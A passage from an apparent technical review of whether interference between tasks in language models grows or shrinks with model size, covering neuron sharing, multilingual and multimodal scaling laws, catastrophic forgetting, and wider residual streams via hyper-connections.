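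This is encouraging, because small cross-talk inside a stable region should have little effect. But a steeper jump does not necessarily mean that a larger model tolerates more interference. Larger models may also have more, smaller regions, so a smaller disturbance could push the stream across a boundary. The larger Qwen2 models show a hint of this, since prompts with similar meanings behaved more like unrelated ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions.

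The experiment measured changes in the output, not loss or accuracy. It also moved the residual stream toward its value on another real prompt, whereas cross-talk is a sum of small errors in many directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* suggests that models can remove some errors of that kind, but it doesn't show whether this ability keeps up with interference as models grow.

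### How far unrelated tasks share neurons

Tasks can also avoid interfering with each other by using different neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

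Researchers estimated which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most for each task. They then replaced those neurons' activity with the same neurons' activity on an altered problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15, and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
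| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The domains are therefore largely separate. Two tasks from different domains shared about 3% of their most important neurons, compared with 13% for tasks in the same domain. Two random sets of that size would share at most 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Some of the shared neurons may serve functions that every task needs, such as putting the answer in the right format.

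If one domain's neurons mainly added noise to other domains, switching them off should raise accuracy in those domains. When Han and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy in the other domains fell slightly on average. This is evidence against strong interference between whole domains, at least from the most important neurons. It doesn't rule out many small disturbances from the other 99.9% of neurons, or interference between unrelated tasks within a domain.

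The same pattern appeared in all six models. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Greater separation therefore seems to come with greater ability, the opposite of what we would expect if the pessimistic claim were true. But GPT-2 is old as well as small, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

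In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a more sweeping argument about individual neurons in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Researchers had long taken neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things as evidence of superposition. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, because it responds to cats but not to a Doberman.

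Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate cases. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

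The larger, newer model appears cleaner, but the two figures count different things, and Zvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison either. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. The percentages come from interpreting what neurons respond to and don't measure how much a neuron's minor responses add to the loss.

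GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream width of 1,600, or 192 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap even if each neuron has only one meaning. In November 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a single neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, most of the interference on any one token must come from overlap between different neurons.

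## Training one model on many tasks at different sizes

The measurements in the previous section come from finished models, usually of one size. Training runs at several sizes test the pessimistic claim more directly, because they can show whether sharing a model hurts performance on each task more or less as the model grows.

A shared model can do badly on a task because it lacks capacity, meaning that no setting of its parameters would let it do every task well. It can also do badly because of gradient interference, where suitable parameters exist but updates for other tasks keep the model from reaching them. Both problems tend to ease as models grow, so a plot of performance against size isn't enough to distinguish them, but a few of the experiments below are.

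### Which features a narrow network learns

*Why Larger Models Learn More* begins with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network learns a mixture of linear regression tasks through a shared layer of width $m$, followed by a separate output layer for each task. Task $t$ supplies a fraction $p_t$ of the training examples, and its answers depend on several features with strengths $s_{t1}, s_{t2},\dots$ in decreasing order. All the features are perpendicular to each other. Leaving out feature $j$ of task $t$ adds

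$$u_{tj}=p_t\,s_{tj}$$

to the loss, which the researchers call the feature's utility. The best network of width $m$ keeps the $m$ features with the highest utility and drops the rest.

Suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying strength by share of examples gives the common task's first four features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width 4 uses all its dimensions for the common task, however long it trains. A network of width 5 also learns the rare task's strongest feature, because the common task's fifth feature has a utility of only 0.04.

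This is a matter of capacity, since even the best network of width 4 ignores the rare task. Training adds a further obstacle, because examples of a rare task arrive far apart and updates for common tasks can undo their effect in between. The researchers prove that the length of the common tasks' gradient in the shared layer is at most

$$2\sqrt{\lambda\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks' signal that the layer has not yet captured and $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on those tasks. If $\delta$ falls a hundredfold, the limit falls tenfold. A wide network can bring $\delta$ close to zero, and from then on common examples hardly change the shared layer. In a narrow network $\delta$ stays large, and the common tasks keep overwriting whatever the rare ones added.

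In the simplest case, a single neuron can align with either a common task or a rare one. Making $G$ updates for the common task multiplies the neuron's alignment with the rare task by about $e^{-2\eta G}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. At a step size of 0.001, 88% of that alignment remains after 64 updates and 8% after 1,280.

The researchers tested this with 32 tasks. They withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied enough examples at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each burst and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt performance at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Changing the gap changes neither the width nor the total number of examples, so a lack of capacity can't explain the effect. The cause is gradient interference, which weakens as the network gets wider.

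The toy network has no superposition, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much features that share dimensions interfere with each other once the network has learned them.

### Rare tasks in OLMo models

The same researchers then pretrained open OLMo language models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks that the models could not have learned from the rest of the data. Both tasks use 100 random vocabulary tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99.

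In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens and a third that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means "true". In modular addition, the third token's value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so a model could not do well on the test just by memorizing the training examples.

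Task frequencies ranged from $7.8\times10^{-3}$ down to $2.4\times10^{-8}$, which the researchers describe as roughly 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did. In modular addition, only the larger models learned to answer unseen examples correctly, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

The gap experiment gave the same result as in the toy network. The researchers inserted $n$ examples of the comparison task every $n$ batches, with $n$ between 1 and 100, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps raised the loss on the task. With 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned from each burst.

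The researchers also found that a model that had learned the comparison task stored the order of the hidden values along one direction of the residual stream in the first layer. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time. Larger models learned this feature and the features needed for modular addition faster.

### What the gradients show

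To measure gradient interference, the researchers computed the gradient of the comparison task over all 10,000 examples and measured its cosine similarity with the gradient from unrelated text in the same batch. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was $0.10\pm0.09$ in the 20-million-parameter model and $0.00008\pm0.02$ in the 1-billion-parameter model.

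A positive similarity means that a step on unrelated text also helps the task, so the average of 0.10 is not itself a sign of harm. The small model's problem is that the similarity varies widely from batch to batch, which the researchers attribute to chance collisions. When a batch contained the task, the full batch gradient had a similarity to the reference direction of $0.08\pm0.02$ in the 1-billion model and $0.04\pm0.04$ in the 300-million model, so the larger model's updates carried a clearer signal.

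Part of this difference probably has the same geometric cause as the inverse-width law: random directions overlap less in more dimensions. The residual stream is 192 wide in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 wide in the 1-billion-parameter model. If the researchers compared the same number of neurons in each, the similarity between random directions should shrink by a factor of about 3.3. The measured spread shrank by a factor of 4.5.

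The measurement covers only selected neurons in the first layer's MLP, not the residual stream, at three model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Even the behavioral tests stop at 4 billion. From 20 million parameters upward, all the models have 16 layers and differ in width, so the experiment doesn't test growth in depth.

The theory also implies that competition never disappears completely. At any width, common tasks can still overwrite some features, those with a utility close to the cutoff. A larger model moves the cutoff toward rarer tasks.

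### Languages that share a model

Developers often train one model on many languages, so languages are the best-studied example of tasks sharing a model at different model sizes. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, a problem known since about 2019 as the curse of multilinguality. If the total amount of text is also fixed, each language gets less training data, so a fair test has to separate the effect of less data from the effect of sharing parameters.

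*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad et al., 2022), an early systematic study, found that how much sharing a model between language pairs helps or hurts depends mainly on the model's size, the amount of data and each pair's share of that data. Substantial interference occurred mostly when the model was very small for its data. Standard transformers with fewer than a billion parameters were large enough to remove most of it, and choosing the proportions of the languages well helped further.

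A simple measure of the interaction is the loss on language A of a model trained only on A, minus the loss on A of a model trained on both A and B. *Interference Matrix* (2025) computes this score for many pairs of languages, and a more negative score means that B harms A more. The score measures the total harm from sharing a model, which can include harm from a lack of capacity. The comparison is also a demanding standard for the shared model, because two single-language models together have twice as many parameters.

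Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To find the cost of adding languages, they fitted

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{P^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in each language. The exponents $\phi$ and $\psi$ describe the interaction between languages. If both were zero, extra languages would cost nothing as long as each kept its own data.

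The fit gave $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. The positive $\phi$ means that more languages need more parameters. The negative $\psi$ means that each language needs slightly less data of its own, because training on one language helps performance on others. To quadruple the number of languages without hurting performance on any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, so each language gets 32% less text.

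These figures imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45, which allows a rough test of the pessimistic claim. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the part of the loss that depends on model size by about 16% at every size, but this part falls as the model grows. If the parameters and the languages both increased a hundredfold, it would still fall to about a fifth of its original value. It would rise only if the number of languages grew faster than about the fourth power of the parameter count.

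This is an extrapolation from a formula in which the penalty has to shrink with size, because the same factor $P^{\alpha}$ divides the whole term. However, the raw losses also showed a smaller relative penalty in larger models. A more serious limitation is that languages have a lot in common, and a model can use much of its knowledge of the world in all of them. The penalty for unrelated tasks could therefore be larger.

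Longpre and colleagues attribute $\phi$ to limited model capacity, but the fit would look much the same if gradient interference caused part of it. Their experiments with pairs of languages better distinguish these two causes. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages and recorded how much text each model needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. In their scoring, zero means the bilingual model needed exactly twice as much text in total, so the second language neither helped nor hurt.

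The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, which means the model needed about 12% and 20% more text, respectively, in the language being tested. A model of this size is unlikely to have run out of capacity for two languages so early in training, so interference is a plausible cause. The effects varied widely between pairs, though, and related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. The effects were also often one-sided. Across all pairs, the effect of language A on language B had almost no correlation with the effect of B on A. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others.

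More recent studies mostly agree that size helps:

- *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) examines models that read text as images. With the data and compute for each language held fixed, adding languages lowered performance on the original ones on all five benchmarks, which rules out dilution. A larger model more than made up the loss. Unlike in *ATLAS*, new languages in a familiar script did about as much harm as languages in new scripts.
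- *English is Not All You Need* (2026) looks at training after pretraining. Adding languages clearly hurt only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on one task, calling software functions. The models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters had no such decline.
- *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) is less clear-cut. Its multilingual models generally did worse than single-language models of the same size on sentence-level tests, and enlarging them made little difference there. The larger versions did much better on whole paragraphs.

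*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a representation's capacity needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, even if every language has to keep a perfect structure. The curse of multilinguality still appears in the paper's trained models, and its severity depends on the data, the compute and the test method. As with the bounds on storing features, having enough room for good representations doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

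### Mixing text, images and speech

Modalities (kinds of data such as text, images and speech) have less in common than languages do, so they are a harder test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) compares a model trained on two modalities with two separate models, each trained on the same amount of data per modality. It calls the result competition if the shared model does worse and synergy if it does better. Relative to the average of the separate models, the extra loss has the form

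$$\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}-C$$

with different constants for each pair of modalities. The first two terms represent competition, which shrinks with parameters $P$ and data $D$, and $C$ is a constant amount of synergy. The sizes at which they cancel out form what the paper calls the competition barrier.

The formula can't represent competition that grows with size. If $C$ is positive, it predicts synergy for any model that is large enough and has enough data. A training run is therefore better evidence than the fit. The researchers trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both together. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on both did better than the two separate models, even though they had twice as many parameters in total.

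*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews newer fits. Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on images and text and found little difference between architectures at large sizes, but smaller models did better if they processed both modalities together from the start. Tao and colleagues (2025) use a learned matrix of interactions, and the best mixture of modalities in their fit depends on compute. According to the review, several of these studies add plain text to a collection of matched images and captions, which changes both the share of matched examples and the amount of data. Their fits therefore don't isolate how much of the synergy comes from the pairing.

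### Whether larger models forget less

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. The original tasks no longer contribute to the gradient, so nothing corrects an update that damages them. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting. If interference got worse with size, we might expect larger models to forget more.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained models forget less of an old task when they learn a new one. They worked mostly with image models, which they taught to recognize five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and then five others. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. The larger models also represented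 different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions.

Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training some pretrained models early, so that they started no better than models without pretraining. The pretrained models still forgot less, so better initial performance does not fully explain their advantage. Among models without pretraining, larger ones had no clear advantage. Those models differed mainly in depth, which may be why the result seems to conflict with *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), which finds that width itself has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

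Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported more forgetting in larger language models. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ models on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, then tested the models' general abilities. The following table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a reading test.

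| Parameters | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Reading, before | Reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 |

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the percentage drop from each model's own starting score. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and all four models ended at about that level. The largest model had the biggest drop because it started highest above chance. Luo and colleagues also suggest that higher starting scores may explain the result. The largest model still had the best scores on both tests after fine-tuning.

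The two studies also used different training procedures. Ramasesh and colleagues tried many learning rates, which set the size of each update, and compared the best trade-offs each model could reach between the old task and the new one. Luo and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples with the same learning rate for every size, and this single procedure may have suited some sizes better than others. The results are compatible if larger models can retain more with good settings but can also lose more with bad ones.

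Later results in language models still conflict. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) finds substantially less forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than in a 0.5-billion-parameter one, and more forgetting as the fine-tuning data grows. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports consistently more forgetting in larger models. It uses LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and suggests that larger models forget less than smaller ones mainly when the new data set is large.

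Other studies find no trend with model size. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had the same trade-off between learning to answer science questions and keeping old abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) still reports severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model, but well-chosen settings nearly eliminated it without sacrificing the new skill.

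### Separating forgetting from a lack of capacity

The clearest trend with size comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text and measured how much the loss on the original pretraining text rose. The increase followed

$$\Delta L=A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bq)\,P\right)^{\alpha}}+E$$

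where $D$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $P$ is the parameter count and $q$ is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The exponent $\alpha$ was between 0.32 and 0.81, depending on the kind of text. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cuts the part of forgetting that depends on size by 52% to 85%. In all 12 cases $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so this part would shrink even if the fine-tuning data grew as fast as the model.

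Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from lower learning rates, which reduce forgetting. The fine-tuning learning rate was a fixed fraction of the highest rate used in pretraining, and that highest rate was about a third as high for the two largest models as for the others.

Mixing in 1% pretraining text reduced forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bq$ times larger would, a factor that ranges from 3.6 to 92. Because this works without extra parameters, much of the forgetting in these models can't have come from a lack of capacity.

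Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied where that reasoning stops applying. Their replay method has the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalizes any change in its predictions on that text. They used it when fine-tuning small models, trained mostly on English, to improve their Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without getting worse at English. But a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had run out of capacity, so every gain in Spanish made its English worse.

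When Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, both with and without replay. Replay made a bigger difference than size. At a fixed size, longer pretraining led to more forgetting because it left less spare capacity.

Differences in how close models are to their limits could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Developers often train all the sizes in a model family on similar amounts of text, which leaves the small models closer to their limits. Comparing models within such a family therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of saturation. A large model could also suffer from interference if it were trained on enough text to bring it as close to its limit as a small one.

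### Damage from perpendicular updates

Interference can be severe even when the gradients of two tasks are almost perpendicular. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The model's mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, but fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

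They then briefly trained the model on mathematics again. The table below compares the results with those of four models, each trained on only one domain.

| Domain | Separate model | After all four stages | After more mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Code | 52.7 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

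A single model could therefore come within two points of the specialist in every domain. Interference caused the nine-point drop in mathematics, since the same number of parameters could hold all four skills. Training on all domains at once avoided most of the loss, leaving mathematics about two points below the specialist. Some sharing also helped. Training on code alone, for example, had raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6.

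During joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had a similarity close to zero over the whole model. But in individual parts of the network, some pairs of gradients consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed. Although the neurons that changed most differed between domains, mathematics and question answering heavily used many of the same neurons, so changes made for one could affect the other.

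Ding and colleagues explain the damage by writing the change in the mathematics loss after an update $\Delta$ as

$$\Delta L = g\cdot \Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the update, and $H$ describes how that loss curves along the path of the update. Once the model has learned mathematics well, $g$ is small, so the first term can be close to zero. The second term can still be large if the update moves the parameters in a direction where the loss curves steeply upward. This curvature then matters more than whether the update points against the gradient.

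To test this, the researchers undid the question-answering updates in selected parts of the model, without further training. They chose neurons that both domains used, that had changed a lot, and whose changes conflicted in direction. Reversing the updates to 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20% of the lost accuracy in mathematics, while reversing them in a random 1.3% slightly lowered mathematics accuracy. Reversing a larger selection of 9.8%, which included parts of attention, recovered 57% with little harm to question answering. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as steeply in the selected direction as in comparable random ones. At some later points the curvature was negative, so this simple explanation does not fit all of training.

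These are single training runs, and the main experiments use only one model size. The pattern recurred, with a smaller drop, in a model from the Phi family. The results don't show whether larger models suffer less from this kind of damage, but they affect how we should interpret the OLMo gradients. A gradient similarity near zero at 1 billion parameters is encouraging for tasks the model is still learning, but the same updates may still damage skills it has already learned.

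### Merging and editing

Merging combines the weights of several models, called experts, that developers have fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Because the experts are trained separately, conflicts between their weight changes appear all at once when they are merged. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, find that the merged model's loss approaches a floor as the number of experts grows, and that this floor is lower for larger models. The gain from merging falls off roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of experts, so each added expert helps less. Larger models already have a lower loss before merging, which explains part of their lower floor, so the lower floor does not by itself show that their experts interfere less.

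Editing changes a single fact by altering a few weights directly, for example to update the name of a country's president. In principle it would be an even cleaner test, because a researcher could make the same edit in models of several sizes and count how many unrelated facts change. There does not yet seem to be a scaling law for these side effects. To find one, researchers would need to compare edits that work equally well at every size, since a weak edit can look harmless just because it barely changed the model.

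## Widening the residual stream without enlarging the layers

If crowding in the residual stream hurts performance, widening the stream should lower the loss. If crowding does more harm as models grow, widening should also help larger models more. Comparing an ordinary wide model with a narrow one doesn't test this, because the layers grow along with the stream. Since 2024, several groups have trained models with a wider stream and layers of nearly the same size as before, which is the closest researchers have come to changing crowding directly.

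### How hyper-connections work

The usual design comes from *Hyper-Connections* (2024). It replaces the single stream with $n$ parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as the original. The model begins by copying the token's initial vector into all of them. Every attention or MLP layer then does the following:

1. It reads a weighted sum of the streams, which is one vector of the original width $m$, and processes it as usual.
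2. It mixes the streams, replacing each one with a weighted combination of all $n$.
3. It writes its output to every stream, with a separate weight for each.

After the last layer, the model adds the streams together and predicts the next token from the sum. If the streams are the rows of a matrix $X$, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$X_{\ell+1}=M_\ell X_\ell+b_\ell^{\top}F_\ell(a_\ell X_\ell)$$

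Here $F_\ell$ is the layer, $a_\ell$ is a row of $n$ read weights, $b_\ell$ is a row of $n$ write weights, and $M_\ell$ is the $n\times n$ mixing matrix. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the equation describes the ordinary residual stream. The weights can be the same for every token, or the model can compute them from the current contents of the streams. Either way they add few parameters, because $n$ is much smaller than $m$.

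Suppose there are two streams and no mixing between them. Layer 3 writes only to the first stream, and layers 4 to 20 write only to the second. If layer 21 reads only the first, it gets layer 3's output without anything from the 17 layers in between. In an ordinary transformer, which has a single stream, it would get the outputs of layers 3 to 20 added together.

Mixing causes problems in deep models because its effects multiply from layer to layer. A gain of 10% per layer would compound to a factor of 3,000 after 84 layers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured total gains that large in a 27-billion-parameter model whose loss surged about 12,000 steps into training. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are never negative and each row and column adds up to 1.

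Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of all the streams stays the same. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. Xie and colleagues approximate such a matrix by alternately rescaling rows and columns for 20 rounds. This approximation cut the largest gain from about 3,000 to 1.6. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer and ended with a loss 0.021 lower than with a single stream. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use the same method.

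### What the extra width is worth

The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the extra width from the effect of the mechanism that uses it. The test models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones and use only a few for each token. They have 25 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token.

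In the simplest version, the read weights are the same for every token, and the layers write to the streams in turn, one stream per layer. This adds only a few parameters per layer and no matrix multiplications, but it lowered the loss by about 0.01 after 400 billion tokens of training. A second series of models was trained on 560 billion tokens to compare richer ways of reading and writing.

| Residual stream | Loss | Average benchmark score |
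|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| Four streams, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5 |
| Four streams, weights computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Four streams, a read weight for every dimension, no mixing | 1.590 | 54.7 |

The simplest weights produced most of the reduction in loss. Computing the weights for each token lowered the loss by only another 0.002, but it raised the benchmark average by 2 points, more than the simplest weights had. Loss alone can therefore understate the benefit of a better-organized stream. The Qwen team adopted the last version, which it calls Gated Residual.

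The Qwen researchers found that mixing adds little once reading and writing are flexible enough, whereas Xie and colleagues attribute 0.022 of a total gain of 0.027 to mixing. The results probably differ because the starting points do. The baseline in Xie and colleagues' ablation reads and writes all four streams with equal weights, so the streams always hold the same vector and the extra width is wasted. Mixing was the first component they added that could make the streams differ.

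*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance, tests wider streams in models with 0.8 billion active parameters. Streams two, four and eight times as wide as the layers lowered the loss by 0.020, 0.028 and 0.035. If interference added 0.04 to the loss at the original width, the inverse-width law would give similar reductions of 0.020, 0.030 and 0.035. But many curves can fit three numbers, and the ByteDance researchers instead fitted a logarithm, in which each further doubling lowers the loss by about 0.007.

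### Why more streams soon stop helping

*xHC* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns in a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters. Going from one stream to four lowered the loss by 0.025, while going from four to 16 lowered it by only another 0.006. Using four streams took 0.6% more computation than using one, and using 16 took 18.8% more.

The inverse-width law would predict almost exactly this pattern, since four streams would already remove three quarters of the interference. *xHC* offers a different explanation, that each layer produces one output vector and writes scaled copies of it to all the streams, so additional streams hold much the same information. To test this, *xHC* gave each MLP three more vectors to write, which the MLP computes from its outputs on nearby tokens with little extra compute. With 16 streams, this lowered the loss by a further 0.014, and the benefit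 increased with the number of streams. However, the added vectors also bring in new information, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the stream's capacity.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, argue that reading is a bottleneck too. However many streams there are, a layer's whole input is a single vector of width $m$. They split each layer into eight groups of attention heads or neurons, and each group reads its own combination of streams and writes its own output. The total number of neurons stays the same. These are the losses for models with about 430 million parameters, all trained on 50 billion tokens:

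| Streams | One shared read and write | Eight separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.071 | not tested |
| 4 | 2.035 | 2.016 |
| 8 | 2.032 | 1.997 |

Going from four streams to eight lowered the loss by 0.003 with a shared read and write, and by nearly 0.020 with separate groups. If four streams had already removed most of the harm from crowding, adding four more should not have helped this much, even with better access to them. The earlier match with the inverse-width law may therefore be a coincidence.

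How layers access the residual stream also matters, even without widening it further. With four streams and otherwise identical settings, increasing the number of groups from one to eight lowered the loss by 0.016.

The read and write weights in this design can be negative, which bears directly on interference because a group can subtract one stream from another and cancel whatever they have in common. With eight groups, allowing negative weights lowered the loss by about 0.011 compared with allowing only positive ones. Some of that benefit may come from easier training, because the positive-only weights change very slowly once they get close to zero.

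### Whether larger models gain more

Li and colleagues also trained models of four sizes, increasing width and depth together and using 20 training tokens per parameter. The four-stream models in this experiment use the ordinary shared read and write.

| Parameters | Loss, one stream | Loss, four streams | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 million | 2.244 | 2.212 | 0.032 |
| 723 million | 2.138 | 2.111 | 0.027 |
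| 1.05 billion | 2.052 | 2.027 | 0.026 |
| 1.45 billion | 1.980 | 1.955 | 0.025 |

The reduction in loss gets smaller as the models grow, but loss also becomes harder to reduce in larger models, so it is useful to compare the reduction with that from ordinary growth. Judging from the one-stream losses, four streams reduce loss by about as much as adding 12% more parameters, with training data to match, at all four sizes. If the pessimistic claim were right, we would expect the benefit to grow with model size, but neither measure shows this.

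The gain from adding streams also shrank with size in larger models. In the mixture-of-experts models that Li and colleagues trained, four streams lowered the loss by 0.019 at 4 billion parameters and by 0.015 at 13 billion. Xie and colleagues report that the relative improvement shrank slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. In *xHC*, four streams raised the average benchmark score by 4.2 points at 18 billion parameters and by 2.7 at 28 billion.

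A wider stream may help more as training goes on. In a ByteDance model with 3.3 billion active parameters, the advantage of a stream eight times as wide grew from 0.025 early in training to about 0.032 after 3 trillion tokens. A model trained on more text may be storing more features in the same space. That would fit the evidence on forgetting, where models pretrained for longer had less spare capacity.

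The gains are small compared with those from enlarging the whole model. From the smallest to the largest model in the table above, the one-stream loss fell by 0.264, about ten times the reduction from using four streams, although the larger model also had three times as much training data. Either crowding in the stream explains only a small part of why larger models do better, or the layers' narrow reads hide most of the benefit of extra room. These experiments also don't widen the output matrix, another possible source of interference, where Liu and colleagues measured overlaps between tokens.

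### Dilution with depth

A wider stream could also help with dilution, which is easy to confuse with interference. As layers add their outputs, the stream's vector tends to get longer, so each output makes up a smaller share of it. If every layer wrote an independent vector of the same length, each output would account for half of the stream's squared length after two layers and 1% after 100.

In 2023, researchers measured this growth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The stream's norm (the length of the vector) grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost fivefold in total. Layers rescale the stream before reading it, so if no later layer reinforced a result from layer 5, it reached layer 41 at about a fifth of its original strength. Most other open models they examined also had long stretches of exponential growth, though in a few the norm fell over some layers.

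The outputs of GPT-2 XL's later layers grew along with the stream, so recent outputs kept their share of it while the share of older ones shrank. The researchers' preferred explanation was that outweighing old content with something slightly larger is easier for a layer than deleting it, because canceling it exactly would require information about the stream's scale.

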